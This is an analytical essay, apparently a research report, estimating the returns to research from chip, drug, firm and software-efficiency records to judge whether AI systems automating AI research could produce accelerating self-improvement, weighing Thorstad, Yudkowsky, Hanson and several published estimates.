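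EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom if ideas were never the main constraint. But an AI company that finds a better training method can use it on its next model without waiting for customers, regulators or competitors. The economy-wide r of 0.29 includes those delays, so it probably understates the returns to research inside such a company.

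### Thorstad's argument against an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives the fullest argument that falling research productivity is a reason to doubt recursive self-improvement. He disputes the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would require growth that keeps accelerating over a very wide range. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

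Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are harder. He cites drugs, crops and Moore's law as examples. He argues that AI researchers might read faster and remember more, but that the remaining ideas get harder to find whoever does the research. Even a small decline in research productivity would therefore become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

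Thorstad is right that better researchers do not make the remaining problems easier. But capability also compounds from one round to the next, and his argument holds only if difficulty compounds faster. In Moore's law, one of his main examples, difficulty compounded more slowly. The effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold while transistor density rose two-million-fold. The evidence from drugs and crops supports him better. He also acknowledges that several models that predict explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity, and he presents diminishing productivity as one of five reasons for scepticism, not as a proof.

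His other reasons do more to limit what the chip record can show. One is that progress depends on things other than thinking. Denser chips require new factories, which cost billions of dollars and take years to build. The research accounts leave out this investment, and they count laboratory equipment as if it were extra researchers. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk estimated that in American research, a shortage of either equipment or researchers is hard to make up with more of the other. If AI multiplied only the researchers, effective effort would rise by much less than the number of researchers.

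Chip designers also used ever-better computers, which the accounts do not count as extra effort. If computing power had made up half of research effort and had grown as fast as chip density, effort would have doubled nearly 13 times instead of four, and r would be about 1.7.

Another limitation is that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the choice of scale, since each 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. But he is right that r for transistor density is a different quantity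 from r for research ability.

With β at 0.2 and no duplication, the loop could work with a weaker link. Progress would accelerate as long as each doubling of density raised research output by more than about 15%. Below that threshold, progress would slow down even though r for density itself was 5. Nobody has measured how much a doubling of chip density raises research output, and for AI the record of software is more useful evidence.

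Thorstad's remaining objection is that fast growth often ends. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but population growth slowed instead. Moore's law has also been running into physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and most forecasters Thorstad cites expected it to end during the 2020s or thought it already had. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts much of this criticism and calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but still considers it credible that self-improvement could substantially change AI capabilities in a short time. A high r could have that effect without lasting forever. In chips it lasted for at least 21 doublings, and five doublings would make an AI system about thirty times as capable.

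## Studies of research firms and teams: why added researchers contribute less

The long-run accounts show that steady progress has taken more and more researchers, but they don't show why. The easy ideas may have run out. Researchers may also repeat one another's work, spend longer learning what others already know, or lose more time to coordination. Expanding fields may have hired less able people. Running out of easy ideas comes from the problems themselves, but the other causes depend at least partly on who does the research, so AI systems might avoid them.

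### Exhaustion of easy ideas

If the remaining ideas are harder, β is high for any researcher, human or machine. The main evidence that they are harder is that chip makers, seed breeders and drug companies have all needed more research over time for the same percentage gain, despite working under very different conditions.

Worsening institutions could still explain part of the decline. Clancy lists several possible causes: companies have pulled back from basic science, the scientific workforce has aged, and scientists are increasingly motivated by citations.

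Yudkowsky, who had a different doubt, questioned how scientific fields would add researchers about as fast as their problems get harder, which they would need to do for science to advance at the fairly constant pace it seems to. Intel can plan its budget that way, but scientific fields take whatever funding they can get.

In the idea production function, the balance can arise without planning. Suppose research effort grows by 4% a year, λ is 1 and β is 2. Technology growth then settles at 2% a year. If it were 3%, keeping up that pace would take 6% more effort each year, so growth would slow. If it were only 1%, effort would grow faster than necessary, so growth would speed up.

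AI researchers would therefore face this cause too, apart from a temporary boost from any easy ideas that people had overlooked.

### Duplicated effort

To see how repetition lowers the duplication parameter, λ, suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. The table shows how many different ideas the researchers try on average.

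| Researchers | Different ideas tried | Gain from the last doubling | λ implied by that doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | – | – |
| 50 | 40 | 78% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 63 | 61% | 0.68 |
| 200 | 87 | 37% | 0.45 |
| 400 | 98 | 13% | 0.18 |

In this example, λ falls as the field gets more crowded, so a value estimated from a small research community may be too high for a large one.

Real estimates of λ are scarce, but the patent records that Fort and colleagues assembled allow rough ones. In the late 1970s, a doubling of a firm's research spending went with a 20% rise in patents, which corresponds to a λ of 0.26. In the 2010s, it went with a 39% rise, which corresponds to a λ of 0.48. These are correlations. The true values could be higher, because large firms may patent a smaller share of what they discover.

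Scientific papers provide indirect signs of crowding. Clancy reports that Staša Milojević counted the different phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles. The number had grown since 1900 but began to fall after 2005, which suggests that more scientists are working on the same topics. Another study Clancy reviews found that the list of most-cited papers changes more slowly in larger fields. New work in those fields may duplicate old work, or it may struggle to get noticed.

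An AI company could prevent much accidental repetition by keeping a shared list of what every copy is working on. In the example above, 100 coordinated researchers would try all 100 ideas instead of 63. But coordination would not help the next 100 researchers, who would have nothing new to try until someone came up with more ideas. Rival companies would still repeat one another's secret experiments.

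### Scale in drug laboratories

Henderson and Cockburn (1996), in *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers*, used detailed internal records from drug companies to compare research efforts of different sizes. They found that larger efforts were more productive, partly because of economies of scale and partly because of economies of scope, which come from running varied projects where knowledge from one can help another.

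An earlier draft by Henderson and Cockburn, *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (1993), studied ten major companies and reported no increasing returns to scale for either whole firms or individual research programmes. It instead found benefits from placing a programme within a larger and more varied research effort. A heart-disease programme might, for instance, share equipment with a diabetes programme and use its findings. The draft also found that knowledge from rival firms may greatly raise research productivity, and that the slowly changing mix of projects explained a significant part of the persistent differences between firms.

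These results suggest that a company gains more from adding new lines of research than from adding people to an existing programme. AI systems could strengthen the benefits of variety by sharing results quickly between projects. The evidence does not suggest that size alone would make each AI researcher more productive.

### Why research stays profitable as it gets harder

Research is profitable for companies on average, which helps explain why they keep expanding their laboratories. In *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009) reviewed about half a century of estimates. They concluded that private returns, which go to the firm paying for the research, are strongly positive and somewhat higher than returns on ordinary capital. The returns to society are higher still, though often imprecisely measured.

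Many of these studies estimate an elasticity, γ (gamma), the percentage by which a firm's output rises when its stock of research knowledge rises by 1%. It is related to the rate of return by

γ = ρ × K/Y

where ρ (rho) is the yearly return on an extra dollar of research, K is the value of the firm's research stock and Y is its yearly output.

If a firm has a γ of 0.1, an output of $100 million and a research stock of $50 million, an extra dollar of research returns 20 cents a year. To raise output by 1%, the firm has to add 10% to its research stock, which costs $5 million. If output and the research stock both grow tenfold, the same 1% gain costs $50 million, so research productivity has fallen by nine tenths. The return is still 20% because 1% of the larger output is worth ten times as much.

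This helps explain why companies keep increasing their research budgets, a question Ando, Bessen and Wang raised. Firms also tend to invest in research until the expected return is close to what the money costs them, so a healthy return partly reflects where they chose to stop. Hall and colleagues therefore warn against treating the return as a "scientific constant".

The elasticity γ is a closer analogue of r than the rate of return is, because it relates proportional gains in output to proportional gains in accumulated research. But γ measures only the effect of a firm's own research. A second elasticity measures the effect of what the firm learns from other firms, and both effects would apply if the whole industry doubled its research. An AI company's profits are even weaker evidence about r, because in a growing market its research could remain very profitable even if r were well below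 1.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed that progress makes research harder to enter, because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge* (Klein, 2009) quotes the summary of his study, which used records of many inventors and found that, over time, inventors had become older at their first invention, more specialized and more likely to work in teams.

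Specialization and teamwork were also greater in fields with more accumulated knowledge, but age at first invention was about the same across fields. Jones explains this with a model in which people choose how broadly to train. Someone entering a field with more accumulated knowledge can learn a narrower part of it instead of studying for longer, and then work with people who know the rest.

The delay alone has a fairly small effect. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by 6.57 years during the twentieth century, according to History News Network's *Science discoveries getting rarer, made by older researchers*. Starting 6.57 years later would shorten a 40-year research career by about 16%. The burden of knowledge could explain a large share of the 41-fold fall in US research productivity only if narrow expertise also greatly reduced researchers' output, for instance because specialists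 miss connections between fields.

This burden should weigh much less on AI systems, because a trained model can be copied at almost no cost and every copy starts with the same broad education. A copy that knows several fields also needs fewer collaborators. The copies would still have to learn about discoveries made after their training, and some expertise is never written down.

### Coordination and team size

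Software engineers have long known that adding staff can slow a project down. Frederick Brooks, who had led the development of a large IBM operating system, made the classic case in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). New programmers need training from the people already doing the work, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 45 pairs among ten people to 190 among twenty.

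Suppose each member of a team spends 1% of working time keeping up with each colleague. A team of 10 then does the work of 9.1 people working alone, a team of 20 does the work of 16.2, and a team of 40 does the work of 24.4. A team of 80 does the work of only 16.8, less than the team of 40. Organizations avoid this by dividing people into groups that rarely need to talk, but some problems are hard to divide.

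Team size is also related to the kind of work teams produce. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products, and found that small teams tended to disrupt a field with new ideas while large teams tended to develop existing ones. They measured disruption by whether later work cites a paper without also citing that paper's sources, which captures only one aspect of originality. If the pattern is causal, a company that put all its AI researchers into one vast team might get plenty of refinement and few new directions, but it could run thousands of small teams instead.

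A chess game illustrates how much communication matters. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played an internet team in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky attributed this partly to the team's having to communicate in words. A player who had analyzed a position could not copy that understanding into a hundred teammates and have each of them explore a different variation. (Kasparov also read the team's online discussions, which, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, substantially weakens the example.)

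AI systems can come closer to this kind of copying. A company can duplicate an agent that has spent hours on a problem, along with its working notes, and give each duplicate a different next step. Merging the results is harder, because some agent still has to read what the others found and decide which findings to trust.

### Dilution of talent

When research expands quickly, new researchers may be less able than existing ones. The share of the American labour force working in research has tripled since the 1960s. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

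Ekerdt and Wu infer research ability from earnings, because nobody observes it directly. People who left research had been earning less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that those on the margin of the profession were less able than average. Researchers' earnings also became more spread out, as they would if the profession were drawing on a broader range of ability. In their model, most of the dilution of researchers' ability comes from the expansion of college education, which brought less able students into the pool employers hire from.

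Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort would largely miss this because it adjusts for graduates' average pay, and college expansion lowered the average ability of graduates in general as well as researchers.

Ekerdt and Wu's newer estimate, in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2026), is a fall of 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. They also give evidence that does not depend on earnings. Scientists and engineers in a later national survey scored lower on an aptitude test than those in an earlier one, while other workers' scores showed no such shift. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year. Ekerdt and Wu caution that differences in experience, including any caused by the burden of knowledge, could explain part of that gap.

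Halving average ability cancels out one doubling of the number of researchers. Effective research effort has therefore grown more slowly than the headcount, and each unit of effort has achieved more than the headcount suggests. Ekerdt and Wu find that correcting for this makes predicted long-run economic growth 1.85 times as high. In their model, long-run growth is proportional to λ/β, so r rises by the same factor. The correction would raise the economy-wide estimate of r from 0.29 to about 0.54, although the two studies cover different periods.

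The thousandth copy of an AI model is as able as the first, so this cause would disappear unless a company ran weaker models to fit more copies on its chips. This is the clearest case of a human pattern that should not carry over to AI. Removing this cause still leaves the economy-wide r well below 1.

### Does science scale "ludicrously poorly"?

Yudkowsky wrote that science "scales ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. His evidence was that the world did not seem to change more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists had grown vastly. To him, an extra decade seemed to be worth much more than extra people. He said he was judging fields he mostly knew from a distance.

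Yudkowsky considered several explanations. Problems may have become harder as fields grew. Discoveries may also have to come in sequence, so that once the best people are working on the current step, the others have little to do. He conceded that if either explanation is right, AI systems spreading onto more hardware would scale little better than human scientists.

Yudkowsky's other explanations concern people. Fields may have to wait for an older generation to retire before they accept new theories. Researchers may pay attention to only a few leaders. People may hold back once someone else has taken the role of hero, though he admitted this was not overwhelmingly plausible. Universities may know how to produce more PhDs without knowing how to produce more good scientists. He favoured explanations of this kind, which centre on scientific bureaucracy and habits and need not apply to other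 minds.

The steady progress with a growing workforce that he started from could mean a high β, a low λ or both. A sudden doubling of staff would be more informative, because λ determines how much progress speeds up immediately and β determines how quickly that gain fades. He also has the impression that a ten-person startup is often about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. That would imply a λ near zero, but the drug-company records don't support a value that low.

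If discoveries have to come in sequence, faster researchers would help more than additional ones. With λ at 0.5, ten times as many researchers would progress only about three times as fast. The same researchers working ten times as fast would progress ten times as fast, because they would do ten months of work, including any repetition, in one month. Yudkowsky similarly expected larger or faster minds to be a better use of computing power than more minds, and better-designed minds to be better than either.

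However, the full gain from speed requires faster experiments too. Yudkowsky pointed out that most laboratories close at night, which suggests they are short of researchers' time rather than equipment. But scientists schedule every minute of use on telescopes and particle accelerators. AI research looks more like astronomy, because its experiments compete for scarce computing power around the clock.

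### Past trends and the Lucas critique

Hanson would trust measured trends more than theories about which causes will disappear. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, he warned that it is "way too easy" to invent new mechanisms and abstractions. He thought people should first test them on familiar cases, and rely on concepts with a good record when reasoning about something as unfamiliar as advanced AI.

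Psychologists have found some support for this approach. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping in detail. Hanson applied the same method to history. He counted four earlier jumps to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred from them that the next jump would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling once every week to month.

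The case against extrapolation comes from a 1976 critique by the economist Robert Lucas. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation, economists observed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. When the Fed then allowed more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices and acted accordingly, so the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasters should model the underlying causes that stay the same when policy changes.

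An r estimated from human research has the same weakness. It combines the difficulty of the problems with the effects of schooling, hiring and conversation. AI systems doing the research would change those effects but not the difficulty. Yudkowsky therefore expected human trends to understate what AI could do. He also pointed out that people choose different precedents. Hanson chose farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and others chose failed prophecies of a new world.

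But under the Lucas critique, a relationship could change in either direction. Most of Yudkowsky's explanations for poor scaling remain guesses, which was Hanson's objection. The work on talent dilution estimates the size of one human cause and removes it from the trend. Until someone does the same for the other causes, the historical r is a reasonable starting point, with an upward adjustment for dilution and a smaller, less certain one for the burden of knowledge. AI researchers may also have inefficiencies of their own that don't appear in records of human research.

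### Whether copies of one model think alike

A lack of variety could also make added AI researchers contribute less. People differ in their training, experience and taste, whereas copies of a model start out identical. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested how varied AI-generated research ideas are. Tang and Yang combined five language models with five methods for generating ideas, most of which let the model search the literature and revise its proposals. In each run, they gave the model five related papers and asked it for a new idea. The experiment produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 research areas.

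A text-analysis model then placed each idea in a space where similar ideas lie close together. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out. They were less spread out in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics. Of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the least spread-out ideas, 11% below the human papers in the areas it covered, but its ideas were the only ones that fell in parts of the literature with about as many citations as later human work.

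The AI ideas also stayed closer to their starting papers than later human papers did. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas raised a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% used a method absent from those papers. Tang and Yang interpret this as mostly modifying or recombining methods to answer existing questions. That may be a fair reading, but a method missing from the five starting papers could be new to the field or already standard in it.

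The study does not directly measure duplicated work. Two similar ideas can each be worth trying, and the human papers had already been selected for publication. Tang and Yang also did not ask copies of a model to divide a problem among themselves, as a company would. Four of the five models were fairly small, and newer models have overtaken GPT-5.4.

Still, the results give some reason to expect that uncoordinated copies would overlap more than uncoordinated people. In the earlier example, 100 researchers choosing at random from 100 ideas would try 63 of them. If copies of one model could think of only 50 of those ideas, 100 copies would try 43, and 200 copies would try 49. A shared list would stop the copies from repeating one another, but they still could not think of the other 50 ideas.

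Using several models might make the ideas more varied. The average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes about a third of the gap with human papers. The remaining gap suggests that the models share many tendencies, perhaps because much of their training text is the same.

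## Software performance records: returns to research in AI and related fields

Software research is the closest precedent for AI systems improving AI systems, because it improves AI programs or similar programs such as chess engines. People did almost all of the work, so the records reflect human hiring, crowding and coordination. But the research involves no harvests, clinical trials or chip factories, and a better program can replace the old one almost immediately.

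### Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth

Researchers usually measure output by fixing a level of performance, such as a score on an image-recognition test, and finding how much computing power programs needed to reach it in different years. Each halving of that requirement counts as a doubling of efficiency. They measure input by counting the people doing the research, usually authors of published papers or staff at AI companies. The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers.

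Karthik Tadepalli makes this calculation for recent AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The growth rates are in log points, which are natural logarithms of growth factors, so 0.69 log points a year means doubling every year. Efficiency grew by 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold, and so doubled about every nine months. Staff at leading AI companies grew by 0.86 log points a year, or 2.4-fold, and so doubled a little less often. Dividing one by the other gives

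r = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of research effort came with a 2.1-fold gain in efficiency, slightly more than needed to break even. Allowing for uncertainty in both growth rates gives a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

The 0.92 figure is a weighted average of four measures. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling price of running language models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, and a sixth to each of the others. The table shows what r would be with each measure alone. The last column also counts experiment compute as research effort, which raises effort growth to 1.15 log points a year.

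| Measure of efficiency | Growth in log points a year | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running language models | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Training language models | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Training image-recognition models | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Training language models, only gains that are the same at every scale | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 |

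A small change in the weights or in the definition of effort can move the average from one side of 1 to the other. The growth rates also come from different periods. The staff figures mostly begin in late 2022, while three of the efficiency measures cover roughly the decade before that.

### The published estimates

Erdil and colleagues made early estimates of the returns to research for five kinds of software in 2024, mainly to demonstrate estimation methods. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill updated some of these estimates and added language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 in Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Eth and Davidson's Forethought report surveyed a wider set of fields.

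The table converts each r into the equivalent progress ratio, which here is the computing power a task needs after research effort doubles, divided by what it needed before.

| Source | Software | r | Range | Equivalent progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 56% |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming (optimization) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 47% |
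| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 37% |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 33% |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 9% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 42% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 27% |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, based on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 44% |
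| Tadepalli | AI software, weighted average | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 48% |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 | 50% to 6% |

All of these are far steeper than an 80% factory curve. On that curve, cutting unit cost by 90% takes about ten doublings of cumulative output, or nearly 1,300 times as much production. By the chess estimate, cutting the computing power needed by 90% takes four doublings of research effort, and by the language model estimate it takes fewer than two.

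Bloom and colleagues' figures are a closer comparison because they also account for research effort. Software's returns to research fall between their values of about 0.3 for the US economy and 5 for chip density.

The rows in the table are not independent. Both Forethought reports draw on earlier work on computer vision, and Eth and Davidson take most of their values of r from Erdil and colleagues. The table therefore contains perhaps half a dozen separate pieces of evidence. Only one of its central estimates is below 1.

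### Why the chess estimate is lower

The chess estimate comes from by far the most detailed record, with 255 measurements of the playing strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, between 2013 and 2024. Erdil and colleagues converted these into efficiency by treating about 99 extra rating points as equivalent to a doubling of computing power. They measured effort by the number of tests the project completed each day on its shared testing platform.

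Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole idea production function gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of only 0.83.

The two answers differ because simple division assumes that progress has already settled at the pace growth in effort can sustain. With the fitted values, 23% growth in testing can sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, as a project might while easy gains remain. It also jumped suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

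AI could have the same problem, but its records contain too little data to tell. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for a whole decade, so they could not determine whether progress was slowing relative to effort. Their estimate of 1.44 is therefore almost the same as the 1.45 from simple division. If the figure for language models needed as large a correction as the one for chess, it would fall from 1.89 to about 0.65.

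For chess, the evidence that more testing sped up progress is statistically significant but fairly weak. Contributors may also have run more tests when the engine seemed promising, which could bias r in either direction. Each test uses computing power as well as a person's idea, so the chess figure partly measures the returns to experiments.

### What a single growth rate can show

With so little data, Erdil and colleagues had to start with an assumption about which values of r were plausible and then adjust it to fit the evidence. Their starting assumption was very broad, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. The vision data narrowed this range to between 0.82 and 2.42. That is a lot of narrowing from a single growth rate, but it relies on the idea production function being the right description of AI research, which cannot be tested with the same data.

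The separate estimates of λ and β are much less reliable than their ratio, r. For computer vision, the median λ is 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic but hope that the errors in λ and β largely cancel in r.

The errors do not cancel out in forecasts of speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average Ho and Whitfill's results for vision, reinforcement learning and language models to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With the first doubling taking 4.5 months, they calculate that fully automated research would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With the same r but a λ of 0.5, reaching that speed would take more than three and a half years.

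The efficiency growth rate is another source of error. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis that found the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Erdil and colleagues used a halving time of nine months for 2012 to 2022. With their figures for effort, a 16-month halving time would give an r of about 0.8 instead of 1.4.

In the wider survey, the rate of progress varied greatly by task. Training efficiency doubled every four to six months for translation, every four months for the game of Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, although the last two figures come from rougher analyses of short periods. Among computer algorithms in general, nearly half of the families examined made essentially no progress on large problems over several decades. Fields that attract AI researchers probably progress unusually fast, so an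 average of well-studied fields may overstate progress in whatever AI systems would have to improve next.

### Who counts as a researcher

Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models uses publications in natural language processing that also involve deep learning (many-layered neural networks). This leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and Ho and Whitfill trace that idea largely to computer vision.

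Counting only AI companies has a similar problem, because they also use academic research. University research has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r, though by how much is very uncertain. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. Dividing the same efficiency growth by that figure gives an r of about 4.4. But most of those people do not work on the most advanced models, and methods developed outside the leading companies may not work at their scale.

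Author counts are a weak measure of research effort even when they cover the right field. They give a student with one minor paper the same weight as the person who designed a leading model, and they miss company researchers who do not publish. Publishing can also grow for reasons unrelated to useful effort. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Could AI slow science?* that the yearly number of scientific papers rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress held steady or slowed. They partly blame universities that reward researchers for the number of papers they publish. If the number of AI authors has grown faster than real research effort, estimates of returns to research based on author counts are too low.

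The number of references in AI papers is even weaker evidence. Longer reference lists might reflect a growing burden of knowledge, with researchers having more to learn before they can contribute. They might also mean that there are more papers to cite, that search tools have improved or that reviewers expect more citations. None of these explanations gives a value of β.

Researchers' average ability may have changed too. If rapid hiring has lowered it, as Ekerdt and Wu found for American research in general, the true r is higher. Very high pay could instead have raised average ability by drawing talented people from other fields.

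### Experiments need computing power

AI companies have bought chips even faster than they have hired people, so an estimate of r that counts only people as research input is too high if the extra experiments run on those chips contributed to progress.

Ho and Whitfill adjust for this using figures for OpenAI since late 2022. Its spending on computing power grew by about 1.3 log points a year and its staff by 0.85. They weight the two by their shares of research spending, and estimate from OpenAI's budget that computing power's share is about two thirds. On this measure, research effort grew by 1.15 log points a year. With efficiency growing by 1.1 log points a year, r is about 0.96.

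Holding hardware fixed makes a much larger difference. In Ho and Whitfill's simple model, research effort is

F = K^(2/3) L^(1/3)

where K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Doubling both doubles research effort. If software becomes twice as efficient on fixed hardware, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, but K stays the same and research effort rises by only 26%. This cuts the effective value of r to a third, from 0.96 to 0.32 for the OpenAI figures, from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision and from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models. The value of 0.32 happens to be the r of an 80% factory curve.

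This is the most serious objection to the higher estimates, because almost the entire range for language models falls below 1 after the adjustment. But the size of the adjustment is uncertain. It assumes that each input's share of a company's spending matches its contribution, which may not be true in an industry short of both chips and skilled people. Ho and Whitfill's figures for computing power's share of spending range from 59% to 75%. For progress to accelerate, the unadjusted r would have to exceed 2.4 at the lowest figure and 4 at the highest.

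More efficient software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency let researchers run twice as many equally useful experiments on the same chips, K would in effect double too, and r would return to 0.96. That would happen if small experiments remained a good guide to how large models behave. If researchers instead had to test each idea in a model close to the largest they could train, more efficient training would mostly lead to larger experiments rather than more experiments.

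### Running costs and new abilities

Most estimates of r measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run the model. For image recognition, training efficiency and running efficiency improved at nearly the same rate. Eth and Davidson cite doubling times of 16 months for training and 15 months for running.

For language models, running costs seem to have improved faster. Eth and Davidson cite an informal analysis in which the amount of text a dollar buys at a fixed level of performance doubled every 3.6 months. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins contributed to this. *The Price of Progress*, one of the sources for Tadepalli's average, removed the effect of hardware and found that the efficiency of freely downloadable models improved 3.2-fold a year, or doubled about every seven months. Training efficiency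 improved only slightly more slowly.

Some of the remaining gain may also depend on growing hardware. Developers can lower running costs by training a small model for longer, or by training it to imitate a larger one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold takes ten to a hundred times as much computing power for training. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep doing this, so estimates based on prices may be too high for the case where hardware stops growing.

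The published values of r could instead be too low, because efficiency measures compare programs at a fixed level of performance and so miss anything a newer model can do that an older one could not. They also mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason at length before answering. Eth and Davidson cite a review in which individual improvements of this kind often raised performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase would. If these gains made AI systems better researchers without a matching rise in research effort, the true r is higher than the published values.

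Nobody has a good scale for measuring gains in intelligence. Ho and Whitfill note that an extra unit of intelligence might be worth a great many extra researchers, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so using it as the measure of output could lower r.

### Gains that depend on the size of the model

Another problem with the record for language models is that much of the improvement came from methods that work better with more computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analysed about 230 models released between 2012 and 2023, and its results imply that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without some of the main innovations to find out where this gain came from.

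Most of the innovations saved less than half of the computing power. Their effects also overlapped, so all the tested changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

The exception was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that needed more computing power. Extrapolating to the scale of leading models in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at larger scales, multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. Everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total gain of about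 3,360-fold.

Measured in logarithms, 88% of this total comes from the two improvements that depend on scale. Suppose a new method's advantage over an old one doubles whenever a company uses ten times as much computing power. If the company increases its computing power tenfold every two years, its measured efficiency will double every two years even if nobody invents anything. That part of the progress will stop when the company stops adding computing power.

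For the same reason, the measured rate of progress depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger modern models that improves by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

The effect on r depends on which gains would recur if hardware were fixed. The table shows several versions of the 2012–2023 gain, each divided by 0.86, Tadepalli's figure for growth in research staff.

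| Gains included | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Log points a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gains, at the scale of leading models in 2023 | 3,360-fold | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| All gains, at a very small scale | 20-fold | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| All gains at 2023 scale except the Transformer | 9.6-fold | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Only gains that are the same at every scale | 2.6-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The bottom row, which Tadepalli includes in his average, is too pessimistic as a forecast. Gains that depend on scale persist on fixed hardware. A company that had 2023's computing power but still used 2012's methods would get the full 3,360-fold gain by switching to newer ones. Fixed hardware only stops the advantage of existing methods from growing, so all further progress has to come from new methods.

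The forecast then depends heavily on whether research would produce another improvement as large as the Transformer. If such improvements continued at the historical rate, r would be about 0.86, and without them it would be about 0.24. We cannot estimate how often such improvements occur from an eleven-year record that contains only one. If research effort grew as slowly over the whole period as the number of computer-vision authors did, all four values would be about a third higher, and the top row would be slightly above 1.

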